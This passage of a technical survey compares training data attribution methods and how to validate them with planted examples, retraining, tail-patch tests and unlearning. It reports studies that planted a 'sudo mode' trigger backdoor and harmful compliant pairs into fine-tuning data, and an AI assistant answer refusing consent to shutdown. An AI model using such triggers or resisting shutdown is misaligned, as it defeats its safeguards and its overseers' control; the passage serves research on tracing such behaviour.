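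2. **Pilot for the LDS, 40 runs.** Fine-tune on ten random halves with four seeds each, and estimate the noise-to-signal ratio on 200 factual questions chosen in advance. At a ratio of 0.5, two seeds lower the correlation by about 11%, which is easy to correct. At a ratio of 5, they lower it by almost half, and the estimate of the noise becomes critical, so more seeds would be sensible.
3. **LDS, 180 runs.** Fine-tune on 90 more halves with two seeds each. Use the pilot halves and 20 of the new ones to choose the damping, then report the corrected LDS on the remaining 70, with an interval from resampling the halves.

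The whole plan takes 260 hours of computation, or $520 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. The standard LDS with 100 subsets and five seeds would take 500 hours, not counting any removal test. Repeating the leave-one-out test described earlier, with 50 deletions and 50 seeds, would take 2,550 hours and provide little information about the effect of deleting 200 pairs together.

A developer who only needs to decide whether to delete those 200 pairs can stop after the first 40 runs. A clear improvement over both controls would support deleting them even if the LDS were low. If deleting random pairs worked just as well, a high LDS would not be a reason to prefer the pairs chosen by the scores.

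## Testing scores on cases where the answer is known

When removing the top-ranked examples has no effect, we still don't know which examples the method should have picked. Researchers therefore also test attribution methods by adding training examples with a recognisable effect, such as invented facts, wrong labels or a trigger phrase. After checking that the model has learned from these examples, they count how many of them the method ranks highly. One trained model can be enough for this test, whereas a linear datamodeling score requires hundreds.

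The usual measures are precision at $k$, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring examples that are planted, and recall at $N$, the share of a query's $N$ planted examples that appear among its top $N$. Both need to be compared with chance. If 20 of 250 training examples are planted, a random ranking has a precision of 8% on average. They also need to be compared with the results of BM25 text search and representation similarity, because planted examples often share words or a topic with the query. If text search finds all the planted examples, finding them with an attribution method does not show that the method estimates influence.

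### Harmful examples, classes and triggers

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports three tests of this kind on the chat models Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers. The tests compared representation similarity with gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf. DataInf is an influence method that averages the inverses of single-example Hessians instead of inverting the average Hessian.

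For one test, they mixed 20 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, with 20, 60 or 230 ordinary instructions. After training on the mixture with 230, Llama2-7B complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on ordinary instructions alone, so the harmful examples as a group caused the behaviour. The table shows how often the example ranked most influential for a harmful answer was one of the 20.

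| Harmful share of data | Influence methods, Llama2-7B | Representation similarity, Llama2-7B | Influence methods, Mistral-7B | Representation similarity, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% | 7.5–35.0% | 98.3% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0% |

Guessing would be right 8% of the time in the last row, so no influence method beat it on Llama2-7B. A result of 0.1% is so far below chance that it probably isn't noise. The scores consistently ranked ordinary examples above harmful ones. Representation similarity did less well further down its list. Only 51.3% of its top 20 examples were harmful for Llama2-7B, and 16.1% for Mistral-7B.

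In another test, Li and colleagues counted a training example as correct if it belonged to the same class as the query. When the classes were five emotions, the influence methods ranked a correct example first 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 89% and 92% for representation similarity. When the classes were ten ways of transforming a sentence, such as reversing its words, the influence methods scored 14% to 54% and representation similarity scored 100%. On arithmetic problems built from ten templates, every method scored at least 94%.

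They also planted trigger phrases such as "sudo mode", which made the model answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. With one trigger, the influence methods ranked an example with that trigger first 72% to 82% of the time. With five different triggers, this fell to between 16% and 43%, while representation similarity stayed above 95%. They did not include a BM25 baseline, although a search for the trigger phrase would probably have found these examples too.

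### Li and colleagues' explanations, and the replies

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results, one of which is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a large model has a low rank compared with the number of parameters, so $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and an influence function reduces to gradient similarity. LiSSA and gradient similarity gave almost the same results in most of their tests.

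A low-rank Hessian is not enough to justify treating its inverse as a multiple of the identity. Low rank means that few directions have any curvature, but the training gradients lie mostly in those directions. In a direction with curvature 1 and damping of 0.1, the true inverse scales the gradient by 0.91, but the approximation scales it by 10. A simpler explanation for the similar results is that LiSSA was run for only 10 steps, when it can need thousands. DataInf differed from gradient similarity by more than 20 percentage points in some tests, which would not happen if the inverse Hessian were almost a multiple of the identity.

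Their next reason is that it is hard to know when fine-tuning has converged. They computed scores at checkpoints throughout training and found that the accuracy of influence methods stayed low and unstable, while representation similarity worked throughout. This is a problem for anyone who has to choose a checkpoint, but it doesn't explain why the scores were wrong.

They think the most fundamental reason is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on ordinary data both moved Llama2-7B's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so a small change in the right direction can have a large effect on the query.

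The experiments also test only certain approximations, and only on LoRA matrices of rank 4. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues more than doubled the linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10 by computing the inverse Hessian more accurately, so the failures of LiSSA and DataInf are not evidence against every influence method.

A more serious objection is that two sentences can both be about anger without training on one having made the model label the other correctly. The model may have learned more from a sad sentence that marks the boundary between anger and sadness. Li and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning new models on only the top-ranked examples. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. This is evidence that they make good training data, but the original model might have behaved the same without them.

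### Invented facts with controlled distractions

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, a test in which the right answer is better defined. They train a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on facts that exist nowhere else, so it can only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. They can also change one property of the data at a time.

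One task teaches functions that each return a constant value. Each function name and each value is a new token added to the model's vocabulary. The documents are short tutorials, test files and reference pages of about 140 words. The query has a form that none of the documents use, such as "The output of f2(67) is". The other task teaches rules for sorting objects, such as sending luggage with a red strap to one queue and all other luggage to another. Its queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

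Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50. In one version of the function task, they also added an equal number of distractors, one-line texts that copy the query's wording but describe a different function. The table shows recall at $N$ for 50 facts, where a random ranking would score 0.02 or less. The last two columns are averages over several values of $N$.

| Method | Functions, $N=1$ | Functions, $N=50$ | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
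|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall falls sharply as more documents state each fact, but much of this drop comes from its settings. For these scores, each gradient was compressed to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. The number of times the model saw each document also changed. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when $N=1$ and four times when $N=50$.

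Recall also doesn't show when a method ranks the right documents above most others but not at the top of the list. Averaged over $N$, TRAK recovered only 36% of the function documents, but a document stating the fact outranked a randomly chosen other document 80% of the time.

### Why the loss hides what the model has learned

The benchmark also led to an explanation for many of these failures. A language model's training loss for one token is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. As with the loss on a test item, its gradient equals that of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, multiplied by one minus the probability:

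$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Suppose a document states that f2 returns v2, and the model now predicts v2 there with probability 0.999. The model learned the fact from this token, but the token gets 1/500 the weight of a filler word predicted with probability 0.5. Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds gradient for training documents, which removes this weighting.

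Distractors make the problem worse for TRAK because its formula restores the factor $1-p$, averaged over each document's tokens. This average was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which the model predicted badly, and below 0.01 for the documents that stated the facts. TRAK therefore ranked a distractor first for every query.

Second, Yu and colleagues scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. A document of 240 tokens may state the answer in only a few places, and averaging over every token dilutes their contribution. For gradient similarity, with distractors and 50 documents per fact, recall was 0.01 with the original score, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with the log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all three tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

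Part of the distractor problem came from length. The distractors had only about 12 tokens, so averaging divided their scores by a much smaller number than it did for longer texts. Summing the tokens' log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for gradient similarity and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Anyone comparing training texts of very different lengths should therefore check whether the scores are sums or averages.

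The changes worked less well on the sorting rules, where the best attribution method, EK-FAC, rose from 0.19 to 0.55, still far below BM25. They also require choosing how many tokens to keep, and real data has no planted answers to tune that number on. The fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues checked had lost 16 to 30 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, so they may differ in other ways from models in normal use.

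Using the log-odds for training documents also changes the score's meaning. The influence function uses the gradient of the training loss, which is the cross-entropy. If a model already predicts a document perfectly, giving that document slightly more weight hardly changes the finished model, so a score near zero is correct. The log-odds score instead emphasises what the model has already learned, which may be closer to what a user wants to know. Higher recall doesn't show whether the log-odds score also better predicts the effect of removing documents. Testing that requires retraining the model without them.

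### Language models trained without the relevant sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on natural text, where nobody can be sure in advance which sentences a model learned a pattern from. They trained full GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and filtered models on the same text without the sentences found to contain the pattern. They tested attribution only on queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The full model probably learned the answers to these queries from the removed sentences.

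The table shows how filtering changed the largest model's accuracy (guessing would score 50%) and what share of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its last correction, and TrackStar combines compressed gradients with a simpler estimate of curvature.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full and filtered | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
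| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was best on all four patterns, but BM25 matched it on the questions. BM25 also found the sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, because a search for "himself" is enough to find them. The attribution methods did better than BM25 on the other two patterns. The percentages are not directly comparable between rows because some patterns are more common in the text than others.

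Many of the other top-ranked sentences contained part of the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to its subject. Such a sentence may have helped the model, and if it did, counting it as a mistake would be unfair to the attribution method. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these sentences, so their influence is plausible but untested. They also used only one seed, and some queries may have entered the test only because the filtered model got them wrong by chance.

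A related experiment supports the guess. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns, again using influence functions to look for sentences that help a model learn a pattern without containing it. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the most influential of these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

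Facts were much harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues trained another model on Wikipedia after removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts with enough support in the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the filtered text also got some new facts right. For example, it could choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once the filter had removed Warsaw.

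Only 19% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences for these facts mentioned both parts, while 66% mentioned just one. An overlapping group consisted of fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### Relevant examples and influential examples

These results depend on the difference between relevance and influence, which planted tests can easily hide. A training example is relevant to a query if it states or illustrates the answer, and influential if the model would behave differently without it. If fifty documents state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, all of them are relevant, but removing any one may change nothing. A document about the capital of France doesn't mention Canberra, but the model may have learned from it how to answer questions about capitals.

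*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced a benchmark that measures relevance. Its main part, FTRACE-TREX, marks which training sentences state each fact. BM25 found these sentences better than every attribution method, even after the layers, checkpoints and normalisation were tuned and TracIn was improved to account for the optimiser's momentum.

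Yu and colleagues used the same data to measure influence. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The data contained 11,522 examples marked as stating one of these facts. They used each method to select the same number of examples to remove, then retrained and measured the drop in accuracy compared with models trained on all the data with the same seeds. The attribution results are averaged over eight seeds and the first two rows over three.

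| Examples removed | Share of marked examples removed | Accuracy drop, 50 facts | Accuracy drop, other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All marked examples | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 points | 4.2 points |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 points | 11.7 points |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 points | 10.9 points |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 points | 15.3 points |
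| Gradient similarity, original | 8% | 7 points | 3.1 points |
| Gradient similarity, log-odds | 17% | 22 points | 8.4 points |

Removing every example marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples that EK-FAC chose using the log-odds lowered it by 44 points, although 73% of the marked examples were still in the training data. A benchmark that counts marked examples would rank BM25 far ahead of EK-FAC, but EK-FAC was much better at finding the examples that the model's accuracy depended on. Park and colleagues had found the same reversal between BM25 and TRAK on this benchmark.

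Using the log-odds also increased the accuracy drop for all three attribution methods, which suggests that its benefit isn't limited to recall. Keeping only the top ten tokens made much less difference here, changing the drop by six points at most.

The last column shows that removing the examples EK-FAC chose also damaged the model's knowledge of other facts of the same kinds, probably because some of those examples teach how to answer a whole type of question. The experiment had no matched random control, so we don't know how much accuracy would fall after removing 11,522 random examples of those types. Still, the damage to the 50 facts was about three times as large as the damage to the other facts, so much of the effect was specific to those 50.

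### Why the benchmarks disagree

Representation similarity was nearly perfect in the tests of Li and colleagues and almost useless in those of Yu and colleagues, probably because the tests defined the right answer differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, harmful requests resemble other harmful requests, and sentences in the same class often get the same response, so a similarity measure suits the task. In Yu and colleagues' function task, the correct documents look unlike the query, while the distractors look almost exactly like it.

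BM25's results also depend on wording. Each invented function has a unique name that appears in both the query and the right documents, so a text search works very well. The names in FTRACE-TREX's facts have the same effect. *FASTTRACK* (2024) paraphrased that benchmark's queries and found that BM25's precision and recall dropped sharply. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* also includes an artificial dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, on which attribution methods came closer to BM25, especially when the training texts expressed facts in varied ways.

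Attribution scores also reflect surface similarity. *FASTTRACK* found that TracIn gave higher scores to sentences with the same missing word as the query, probably because predicting the same word produces similar gradients. TracIn also missed training examples that supported the right answer but phrased the question differently.

In DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, BM25 falls behind some attribution methods. The benchmark differs from FTRACE in its training data, queries and tasks, so comparing the two can't show which difference is responsible. Jiao and colleagues warn that confounding factors in the tasks and data can affect results on fact tracing and on filtering toxic or biased examples. A test that resembles the intended use in its wording, repetition and definition of a correct answer is therefore a better basis for choosing a method than average rank across benchmarks.

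### Building a test for a particular model

The developer whose model names Sydney as the capital of Australia could plant a small test in the same fine-tuning data:

1. Invent 20 countries and their capitals, and write five question-and-answer pairs about each in different words. These 100 pairs add only 0.5% to the 20,000 in the training data.
2. Add 100 decoys that copy the wording of the test questions but concern other invented countries. They should have different answers from the planted facts. The distractors of Yu and colleagues ended in the same answer as the fact they were meant to distract from, so they may have had some real influence on it.
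3. Fine-tune with three seeds on data with the planted pairs and three seeds on data without them, keeping the decoys in both. Use only facts that all three models trained on them answer correctly and none of the others do. At an hour and $2 per run, this costs $12.
4. Compute recall at 5 for the attribution method, BM25 and representation similarity. A random ranking would score about 0.02%.
5. Choose the damping, the loss and the number of tokens on half of the facts, and report the results for the other half.

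Such a test is good at detecting gross failures. If recall is below that of both baselines, the method is missing documents the model is known to have learned from. If the planted pairs cluster at the bottom of the ranking, the sign of the scores may be reversed. If decoys fill the top, the scores probably reflect wording or text length.

High recall is weaker evidence, because the test only measures which examples rank high, not whether their scores are the right size. Unplanted examples near the top aren't necessarily mistakes either, since some may have taught the model how to answer questions about capitals. To find out, the developer has to remove them and retrain the model.

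Planted facts are also easier to trace than most real behaviour, because only a few documents could have taught them to the model. The error about Sydney may have hundreds of small causes in the fine-tuning data. Or the model may have learned it in pretraining, in which case no fine-tuning pair is responsible, but the attribution method will still return a ranked list.

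## Checking scores when full retraining is out of reach

If the error about Sydney comes from pretraining, the removal tests described so far are impractical, because each comparison would take several new pretraining runs and many developers can afford only one. Researchers working with large models therefore use tests that need less compute. They compare scores with how the model responds to small changes around its finished state, take one extra training step, make the model unlearn some documents, study a smaller model, or build a model in which they can switch off parts of the training data.

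### A chain of evidence at 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used the curvature approximation EK-FAC on four language models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, to look for the pretraining sequences with the most influence on chosen answers. One answer came from an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but covered unrelated subjects, such as coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly.

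That conclusion rests on several steps, and the researchers tested only some of them. They checked the scores' accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes a small adjustment to the finished model, rather than against retraining. On small networks trained on tables and images, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the slower LiSSA solver did, and better than gradient similarity. The same held for five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model, although the PBRF could only be approximated there. They did not repeat the check on the three larger models, so it covers only the small model in the comparison between small and large models. They also leave open how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training.

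The search for influential sequences is the next weak point. Computing a gradient for every pretraining sequence would have taken too long, so Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. First, they scored only sequences that a text search (TF-IDF, a relative of BM25) picked for sharing words with the query. This favours overlapping words, so it can hide abstract influence. Second, they scored at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, about 5 billion tokens. This avoids the bias but covers only a fraction of the corpus, and they think they probably missed more influential sequences.

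They also usually left out sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such scores are errors or real effects. If some are real, the published lists make the model's dependence on its data look more sensible than it is.

Finally, many of the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores describe how pretraining made such answers possible in a smaller model, and they don't account for fine-tuning.

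A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely. No sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight plotted queries, and scores above 0.1 were rare. By comparison, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −69 if each token has a probability of one half. If the estimates are roughly right, these answers came from a great many sequences.

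Some of the findings can be tested without pretraining a model. One is that a training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A developer could test this by fine-tuning a model on invented facts stated in one order and then asking about them in the reverse order.

### The tail-patch test

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and scored every passage for 5,415 factual queries. Their method, TrackStar, represents a text $z$ by the vector

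$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

and scores a passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. $V$ is the optimiser's running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, and $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 numbers. $R$ approximates the curvature, using gradients from the queries as well as the training data. This reduces the weight of whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. The stored vectors took up 87 terabytes.

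To check the scores, they used what they call a tail-patch test:

1. Start from the final checkpoint and keep the pretraining settings.
2. Take one training step on a single retrieved passage.
3. Measure the change in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Return to the checkpoint and repeat for each of the ten highest-ranked passages, then average over passages and queries.

This takes 54,150 training steps per method, far less computation than pretraining the model again.

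They ran the test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, some of them marked as stating particular facts, and on C4 itself. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact, and the average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points. Gecko is a text-embedding model used to search by meaning.

| Method | Fact found, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | Fact found, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
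|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| Sentences marked as stating the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but one training step on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as one on BM25's. Even the sentences marked as correct had less effect than TrackStar's passages. This matches Yu and colleagues' removal experiment on a much smaller model.

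Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported the answer only indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Others mentioned only one of the names in the question, or repeated the answer many times. Some were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

A tail-patch test shows what the finished model would learn from a passage now. If the model learned a fact from that passage early in pretraining, it may have little left to learn from it. Chang and colleagues suggest that this kind of saturation may partly explain why TrackStar found fewer fact-stating passages for the most common facts. The test also can't show whether the model would have learned the fact without the passage.

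The test also favours gradient methods. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one more training step, so a method built on gradients partly predicts the test's result by design, whereas BM25 does not use the model at all. Even so, on C4, a version of TrackStar without the curvature matrix or the scaling of gradients to equal length raised the probability by only 0.04 points, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients filled its lists. Adding back only the scaling increased the gain to 1.95 points.

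A rise in the answer's probability may also have little to do with the fact in question. A passage that repeats "English" could make "English" more likely as the answer to every question about languages. Measuring the gap in probability between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, on this question and on others like it, would help separate this general effect from one specific to the fact.

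The experiment also shows that a small benchmark can make a method look much better than it is at full scale. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first correct sentence) was 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query, but 0.001 across all 19.6 million sentences.

### Scoring groups of documents and unlearning them

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, average scores over groups of documents because they consider scores for single documents too noisy. They sorted the public training data of the language model OLMo3-7B into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They took up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, and used TrackStar to score them for four sets of test questions. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge covers school science,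 and the other two contain exam questions on social science and on science and technology (STEM).

Across the 576 groups, the scores for SocialIQA correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three tests, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Stories and conversational formats tended to support SocialIQA, while technical documentation supported the others.

Much of this contrast comes from one group, texts labelled as both literature and customer support. It scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA and well below average for the other tests. That one score accounts for about 44% of the total variance in SocialIQA scores across the 576 groups. Leaving the group out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to roughly 0.35 to 0.37, so SocialIQA would still differ from them, but less sharply.

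Averaging over 10,000 documents cancels errors that are independent between documents, but not errors that a whole group shares, such as a bias towards short texts. An average also ignores how large each group is. The largest group in the full corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a small group with a high average may have contributed little to the model in total.

To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to do worse on chosen documents while preserving its performance on others. For each topic and test, they made the model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from unlearning random documents on the same topic. They used 24 topics, with three seeds each. The table gives the median extra loss from unlearning the high-scoring documents.

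| Test | Extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| STEM exams | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science exams | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. The SocialIQA result has a p-value of about 0.00001 when all 72 comparisons are counted separately, but 0.022 when the three seeds for each topic are averaged first. The second figure is safer because runs on the same topic are not independent. According to the abstract of the paper's later version, unlearning also had selective effects on two other open models, but the map of influential groups differed between training corpora.

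It is also unclear how well the random documents match the chosen ones. The paper describes sets of equal size, but the release page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 200 high-scoring documents and 1,000 random ones.

### Why unlearning confirms only part of the claim

The test above compares documents within a topic, so it gives little evidence about whether the right groups scored highest. A separate experiment compared topics by unlearning 2,000 documents from each. Unlearning documents on education and jobs did the most damage on average over the four tests, but most effects were hard to distinguish from the effect of unlearning documents drawn at random from the whole corpus. Matlin and colleagues did not unlearn any of the 576 groups separately.

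Unlearning also resembles the scores it is supposed to check, because the damage from one unlearning step is roughly proportional to the gradient similarity between the document and the query, as in the tail-patch test. If unlearning high-scoring documents does extra damage, that shows the gradients still predict what happens over many steps. It doesn't show that the model learned the skill from those documents, because unlearning a text can damage abilities the model learned from other texts.

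If unlearning the chosen documents leaves the skill undamaged, the result is also ambiguous, because the documents may not matter or the unlearning may have failed. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes experiments by Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach in which facts that appeared often in pretraining were harder to erase, and whether unlearning seemed to work depended on how they measured it. A developer should therefore check that the model has lost the documents' content before concluding that they did not matter for the skill.

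### Smaller stand-ins and limited access

When a model's owner provides only its outputs, investigators can't compute its gradients, but they can train a stand-in on the same data and compute scores from that. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports that the stand-in's scores were a good approximation when it belonged to the same architecture family as the original model, even if its size differed. Scores from a stand-in in a different family did not match, even after the researchers had trained it to imitate the original's outputs, since two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients.

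Untrained models also gave useful scores, which could help a developer choose data before paying for a training run. But an untrained model has learned nothing, so its scores can reflect only the examples and the architecture. This suggests that an attribution method can do fairly well on a benchmark without detecting what a particular model has learned.

The linear datamodeling score can't detect this problem because it checks attribution scores against newly trained models, so the result is the same whichever existing model the investigator wants to explain. A stand-in can therefore score well by predicting what training usually produces and still be wrong about the deployed model.

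Researchers can retrain small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used influence functions to find the pretraining samples that helped particular attention heads form in Pythia models. Removing a small share of the high-influence samples from pretraining hindered those heads, while removing random samples did not.

Whether such results hold for a larger model probably depends on the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues' two lists for the shutdown answer had little in common, so an 810-million-parameter stand-in would have been a poor guide to the 52-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues found that passages stating the fact ranked higher as models grew and trained for longer. A developer can look for such trends by training stand-ins of two or three sizes, with at least two seeds each. The ranking is more likely to carry over if rankings from different sizes agree about as well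 as those from different seeds of one size. If agreement falls steadily as the gap in size grows, extrapolating to a much larger model is risky.

### Image generators with removable training data

Attribution methods for image generators often disagree about which training images matter. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compared the top-ranked images from several methods and found that almost no method shared more than 35% of them with any other. Some methods must be missing influential images, unless no single image has much influence.

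Dai and Gifford (2026) investigated that possibility in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, using a model designed for exact removal of training data. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. Their diffusion ensemble averages the predictions of several such models at every step, and each model is trained separately on part of the data. Switching off every model that was trained on a given image removes that image's influence completely.

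Each image goes to a different combination of components, and every combination is the same size. With four components and two per image, there are six combinations. If only components 1 and 2 saw an image, turning them off leaves no component that saw it, while every other image was still seen by component 3 or 4. Twenty components with ten per image would be enough for 184,756 images, whereas leave-one-out retraining would need a new model for each image.

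The counterfactual radius measures how much a generated image depends on the training data. It is the largest change that results from removing any one unit of data and generating the image again with the same prompt and random noise. A unit can be one training image, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. As the training set grew, the average radius shrank, roughly following a power law, whether they compared pixels or image content. They call this attribution decay, and it also occurred for whole people and whole artists.

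Dilution doesn't seem to fully explain why removing an image has less effect in a larger dataset, where it is a smaller share of the total. In a test on handwritten digits, researchers divided training sets of different sizes into 96 units and removed one unit at a time. Removing about 85 images from 8,192 changed the output less than removing about three from 256, although the share was the same. The researchers suspect that large datasets contain the same useful features many times over, so other images can make up for the missing ones.

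The ensemble could have affected the result in either direction. Only some components train on a given image, so averaging may weaken its effect compared with an ordinary model. But switching off components also removes some of what the model learned from other images, which should make the changes larger. The researchers therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, including one for each image left out of sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, and found the same decline. This confirms the trend in ordinary models only for small sets of simple images. Commercial generators train on up to about a billion images, far more than either experiment used.

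A small radius still allows some change. In a version with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed exactly the same no matter which training image was removed. In the other experiments, whether an image counts as unaffected depends on how much change one ignores. There are also exceptions in the opposite direction, as large commercial models occasionally produce near copies of training images.

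Similarity became a worse guide to influence as datasets grew. One ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated an image whose closest match was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's paintings left the image largely unchanged.

### When every single removal changes nothing

In WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release about the study, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data does not change an output, that piece did not affect it. If the same is true of every piece, he says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

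The argument is sound if attribution means finding a single example that the output needs, but an output can depend entirely on the training data without needing any one example. Suppose any one of the 50 documents that name Canberra as the capital of Australia is enough for the model to learn the fact. Every leave-one-out effect is then zero, but removing all 50 makes the model fail. The Shapley value gives each document 1/50 of the credit. Both results are correct, because leave-one-out measures whether a document was necessary, while the Shapley value divides up a joint effect.

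The distinction matters in disputes over copyright and payment. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable outputs may appear to undermine a claim of infringement, which normally requires showing that the copier had access to the work. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, doubts that critics of AI will accept an argument that seems to excuse copying if it happens on a large enough scale. The experiments can't settle whether using the works for training was lawful, or what a large group of artists should be paid collectively. Dai and Gifford say that their results do not rule out attribution to larger groups.

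Influence functions have the same problem. They estimate the slope with all 50 documents present, and it is also close to zero if the other 49 make up for a small loss of weight on one. The method still returns a ranking, but differences between tiny scores may be mostly approximation error. A top-ranked document then can't be treated as the source of the behaviour. At most, its score is evidence that similar documents push the model in a certain direction, and testing this requires changing many of them together.

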